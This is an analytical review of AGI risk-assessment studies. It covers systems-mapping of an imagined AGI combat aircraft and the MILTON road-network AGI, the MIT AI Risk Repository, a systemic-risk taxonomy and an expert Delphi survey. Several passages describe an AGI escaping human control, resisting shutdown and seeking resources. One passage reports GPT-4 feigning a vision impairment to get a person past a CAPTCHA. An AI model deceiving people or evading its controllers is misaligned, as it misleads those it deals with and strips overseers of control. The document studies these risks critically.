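Nobody can list every task for a machine that can do almost anything, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes a similar point about today's AI, whose general-purpose nature makes exhaustive scenario building difficult. But a team can still give more detail by describing an AGI with a particular job, such as managing traffic, including its duties, its controllers and the information it needs. The eight researchers tried this, first with a combat aircraft and then with a road network.

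### An imagined combat aircraft

In *When tomorrow comes* (2024), Salmon, McLean and colleagues assessed an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. They presented earlier work on the aircraft in two conference papers, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022) and *Summoning the demon?* (2023).

The researchers first imagine the system in enough detail to map it, then map it using two methods. Work domain analysis arranges the system in layers, from its overall purposes down to its physical parts, and shows which parts serve which purposes. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) uses three networks: one for the tasks, one for the people, organisations and machines that carry them out, and one for the information they use. The researchers can then combine the networks to see which information must pass from one task or agent to another.

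Next, the analysts test the maps one part at a time. On the first map, they disable a node, such as a function or a piece of equipment, and consider what the system could no longer do. On the second, they cut a link and consider what happens if the information doesn't arrive. Suppose a link carries the aircraft's plans to its human controllers. If it were cut, the controllers might not learn of a mistaken attack in time to stop it. The analysts record the consequence and restore the link before cutting the next one. At the end, they sort the recorded risks into groups.

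Salmon and colleagues ended up with five categories. The table sets them beside the nearest categories in the review, though the matches are approximate.

| Aircraft study | Nearest category in the review |
|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | None; poor quality appears only as a result of the race to build AGI |
| Goal alignment | Unsafe goals; poor ethics |
| Super-intelligence | Loss of control; existential risks |
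| Over-control | Loss of control, in part |
| Enfeeblement | None |

The biggest addition is poor performance. The sixteen articles mostly concerned the risks of a machine that was too capable, but an aircraft can also be dangerous because it does its job badly. Enfeeblement is also new. The word usually refers to people losing skills or independence as they leave more to machines, so an AGI that works exactly as intended could cause it. The race between developers has no category of its own, probably because a map of an aircraft in service begins after the aircraft is built.

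Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks. They single out goal alignment and super-intelligence as risks that conventional safety management has never had to deal with. This distinction helps engineers see which risks need new methods. Their recommendation of controls on developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system is less of a discovery, because the project had planned these three kinds of controls from the start.

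### An imagined road network

For the road study, the same eight researchers imagined MILTON, a government-owned AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. It has to make the roads safe, efficient, environmentally sustainable and affordable. The team mapped five main tasks, 33 agents (including MILTON, cyclists, the police and social media) and 41 kinds of information. One analyst then broke the links in this map, and the others checked the results.

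The team identified 363 risks this way, most of them mundane. For example, if crash data doesn't reach the vehicle manufacturers, they can't use it to design safer cars. The team linked 73 of the risks to poor public relations, which the review's categories don't mention, and suggested that an unpopular MILTON might be removed. Only 21 risks, about 6 per cent, involved MILTON escaping human control.

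McLean and colleagues write that more than 80 per cent of the risks concerned safety or efficiency. They labelled 183 risks as safety and 132 as efficiency, but many risks had more than one label, so the true share could be anywhere from 50 to 87 per cent, depending on the overlap. They also state that the network of agents contained only the two-way links between MILTON and the other 32 agents. That allows at most 64 links, but they report 546. Their finding that the agents are unusually well connected must therefore come from a fuller network than the one they describe.

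### From an imagined system to a risk estimate

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The road study lists 363 things that could go wrong but doesn't estimate the probability or severity of any of them. That number also depends on how finely the team divided the map. For example, splitting "traffic status" into speed and congestion would have added entries without making the roads more dangerous.

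The list also depends on what the researchers already believed about AGI. In one entry, MILTON's controllers fail to pass on its objectives, so it might choose its own and escape their control. Breaking the link shows that MILTON would not receive its objectives. The idea that it might then choose its own and escape control comes from earlier theory, which the researchers cite, that intelligent agents tend to resist being switched off and to seek resources. Nobody outside the team checked the maps or the risks. McLean and colleagues explain that no such system is under development, so there are no experts on it to consult, but outside specialists in traffic control or machine learning could have tested parts of the work.

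As evidence that such behaviour is already appearing, they cite a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would help it past a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated programs. The test is relevant because it shows a real model deceiving someone to complete a task. But the person was a stranger, and the test doesn't show a model hiding its plans from its controllers or trying to avoid being switched off, the behaviours that matter most for MILTON.

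An imagined system is more useful for writing a specification. Each broken link identifies information that somebody must receive, so a designer can add a second channel, an alarm or a rule that the machine stops when its controllers can no longer see its plans. These precautions could be worthwhile even if nobody knows how likely the failure is.

To produce an estimate from this, the team would need to know how often each link fails, how often the failure leads to harm and how bad the harm is. Present-day traffic systems could supply at least rough figures for lost crash data or a broken road sensor. No comparable record exists for an AGI that starts lying to its controllers, so any probability for that would still depend on expert judgement.

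## How others have used and judged the review

Outside researchers have mostly used the review as material for longer lists of AI risks. The fullest use is in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The first version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 777 risks from 43 documents, and the version published in the journal *Patterns* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) had 1,725 risks from 74. The researchers wanted a common reference because people who write about AI risk often use one word for different dangers. "Privacy", for example, can mean protection from a model leaking its training data or from a government spying on its citizens.

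### How the Repository sorts risks

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that proposed ways to classify AI risks. They copied each document's categories and subcategories, keeping the original wording where they could, and sorted the entries once by cause and once by type of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links each risk to its source, with quotations and page numbers, so readers can check the sorting.

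The team built each scheme by repeatedly testing an existing one on a sample of risks and changing it where the risks didn't fit. The scheme for causes is based on a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy, whose earlier article on confining AI is one of the sixteen articles in the review. Coders decide whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They can answer "other" when a description is mixed or unclear. The scheme for harms is based on a list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and now has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

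If someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the cause is human, intentional and post-deployment, and the harm belongs in the disinformation subdomain.

### What the Repository did with the review

Slattery and colleagues describe the review as one of the few systematic reviews in the field and note that it is limited to AGI. They also used it to check their own search. Their screening software learned from the screeners' decisions and ranked the most promising records first, so that people could stop before reading everything. They could stop only after four key papers, including the review, had turned up. Three had, but the fourth was several thousand records further down. The team attributed this to a bug, switched to another model and found the missing paper, which they don't identify, within two records. Choosing the review for this test shows that they thought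 it clearly relevant, but they did not appraise its quality.

When coding the review's risks by cause, the coders attributed some to humans, some to AI and some to neither clearly, and placed risks both before and after deployment. But they marked none as clearly intentional or unintentional, which is true of only three of the other 71 coded documents. The subject does not explain this, because the coders marked 52 per cent of the whole database's risks from AI pursuing its own goals as intentional and 14 per cent as unintentional. The distinction matters because a team that builds an unsafe AGI by mistake may need better testing, while a team that knowingly risks building one may need a regulator to stop it.

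When coded by harm, the review covers two of the seven domains and four of the 24 subdomains. The published codes apply to the review as a whole, so this table's matches with individual categories are inferred from the definitions.

| Category in the review | Likely subdomain in the Repository |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| Unsafe goals | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
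| Development of unsafe AGI | Competitive dynamics |
| Poor ethics, morals and values | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Inadequate management | Governance failure |
| Existential risks | No subdomain of its own |

Ethics can fit under capability because that subdomain includes failures at tasks that need moral reasoning. This placement treats morality as a skill. An AGI that reasoned well about right and wrong but ignored its conclusions would fit better under conflicting goals.

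The review has no entries in the Repository under discrimination, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, or human–computer interaction. The sixteen articles it covered also touched on the environment, jobs and terrorism, but its six categories leave these subjects out. The Repository has subdomains for all three but lists the review under none of them, probably because its coders worked from the categories.

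The review covers four subdomains, below the median of eight, but a specialised document would be expected to cover fewer. Everitt and colleagues' survey of AGI safety covers only five, and a long report on the risks of interacting AI systems covers one. The exact counts are also somewhat uncertain, because only one person coded each risk and the team has not tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

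### A much larger search

| | McLean and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of AGI | Classifications of AI risks in general |
| Database search | August 2020 | April 2024 |
| Records found | 136, including duplicates | 17,288, without duplicates |
| Documents included | 16 articles | 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 15 reports and 8 conference papers |
| Output | 6 categories | 1,725 risks, with 7 domains and 24 subdomains |

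Comparing the review's six categories with the Repository's 1,725 entries is misleading, because the entries are counted before grouping and the same danger can appear many times. The six categories are more like the Repository's seven domains.

Timing explains much of the difference in the number of documents. All but five of the Repository's 74 came out after 2020, so McLean and colleagues could not have found them. Of the other five, the journals-only rule excluded the survey by Everitt and colleagues and a 2016 conference workshop paper by Yampolskiy, which the Repository team thought good enough to build on.

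The comparison cannot show how many articles on AGI risk the review missed, because Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications and rejected documents about a single kind of risk. They would probably have rejected Nindler's article on the United Nations, for example. Only four of their 74 documents were mainly about AGI.

A larger search also needed other ways of finding documents. Only 21 of the 74 came from the database search, and the other 53 came from reference lists, later citations and experts' suggestions. McLean et al.'s database search did rather well by comparison, supplying eleven of the review's sixteen articles.

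Slattery and colleagues were more careful about procedure. They registered a protocol in advance, and two people screened titles and abstracts independently. But they later added two exclusion rules and left 9,343 records unscreened when the software's results suggested that few relevant records remained.

### The citation record

Google Scholar listed 199 citations of the review on 21 November 2025. This made it the tenth most-cited document in the Repository. The most cited, a 2021 paper on language models by Weidinger and colleagues, had 1,106. Slattery and colleagues give the review a rate of about 100 citations a year, counting from its issue date in 2023. Counting from its online publication in 2021 gives about 50 a year. If the other documents' rates stayed the same, this would move the review from ninth to seventeenth by citation rate among the twenty most-cited documents.

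An undated copy of the publisher's page for the review shows 23,866 views and 15 citations in Crossref, a registry that publishers use to link references. The difference between those 15 citations and the 199 in Google Scholar is a poor measure of growth, because Google Scholar also includes many theses, preprints and reports.

The totals also don't show whether those who cite the review use its findings. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a later systematic review led by Risto Uuk, a co-author of the Repository, does use them. Uuk's team looked for large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. They started with 1,781 records, kept 86 documents and derived 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. McLean et al.'s review is one of the 86, and Uuk's team quotes its definition of the control category as evidence for their own "Control" category.

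Their separation of risks from sources partly fixes a problem in the review, which lists causes and outcomes side by side. The review has risk categories for two subjects that the newer scheme lists as sources, "dangerous development races" and "lack of ethical decision-making". The separation is incomplete, since misalignment appears both in the definition of the "Control" risk and among the sources.

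Only two of the review's sixteen articles, Nindler's and Torres's, are also among the 86. Some of the others may have been irrelevant to systemic risk, but the small overlap also suggests that the choice of search terms strongly affects which articles are found. Uuk's team required phrases such as "existential risk" or "societal impact", whereas the review relied on particular names for advanced AI. The inclusion of Torres's article is odd, because *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* excludes magazines and the article ran in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The review also included the article against its own rules.

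No published critique devoted to the review seems to exist. The Repository team summarised it in December 2024, repeating its six categories and the gaps it found in the literature without criticising either. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the review is sound, because neither the Repository team nor Uuk's team needed the review to be right in order to take a list of risks from it. Uuk's team state that they do not judge whether the risks they record are plausible, and the Repository team copied categories without checking the articles behind them.

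### What 272 experts thought

McLean and colleagues did not estimate how likely or severe the risks they identified were, and the Repository has no such estimates either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the Repository's 24 subdomains in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. Scott McLean and Paul Salmon are among the study's authors, many of whom served on the panel.

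The experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical precautions in place, five risks remained above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

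Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tied for the top severity score, with chances of catastrophe of 21.5 and 16.6 per cent respectively. Weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power and false information completed the top five. The Repository lists the review under only one of these five risks, competition. This slightly understates the review's coverage, since an AGI would need dangerous capabilities to escape control, and Slattery and colleagues cite the review when they describe those capabilities. But an organisation that planned only for the review's six categories could still miss most of the risks that worried this panel.

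The panel's estimates are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The estimates are also hard to combine because the risks are not independent. Even with precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would exceed 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. But an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and competition does much of its harm by making other failures more likely.

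The definition of catastrophe also covers both human extinction and a cyberattack that costs $100 billion but kills nobody. Saeri and colleagues mention an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Their own panel's figures can't be compared with that estimate, because their scale has no separate level for extinction. The study therefore gives no estimate for the most serious outcome in the review's category of existential risks.
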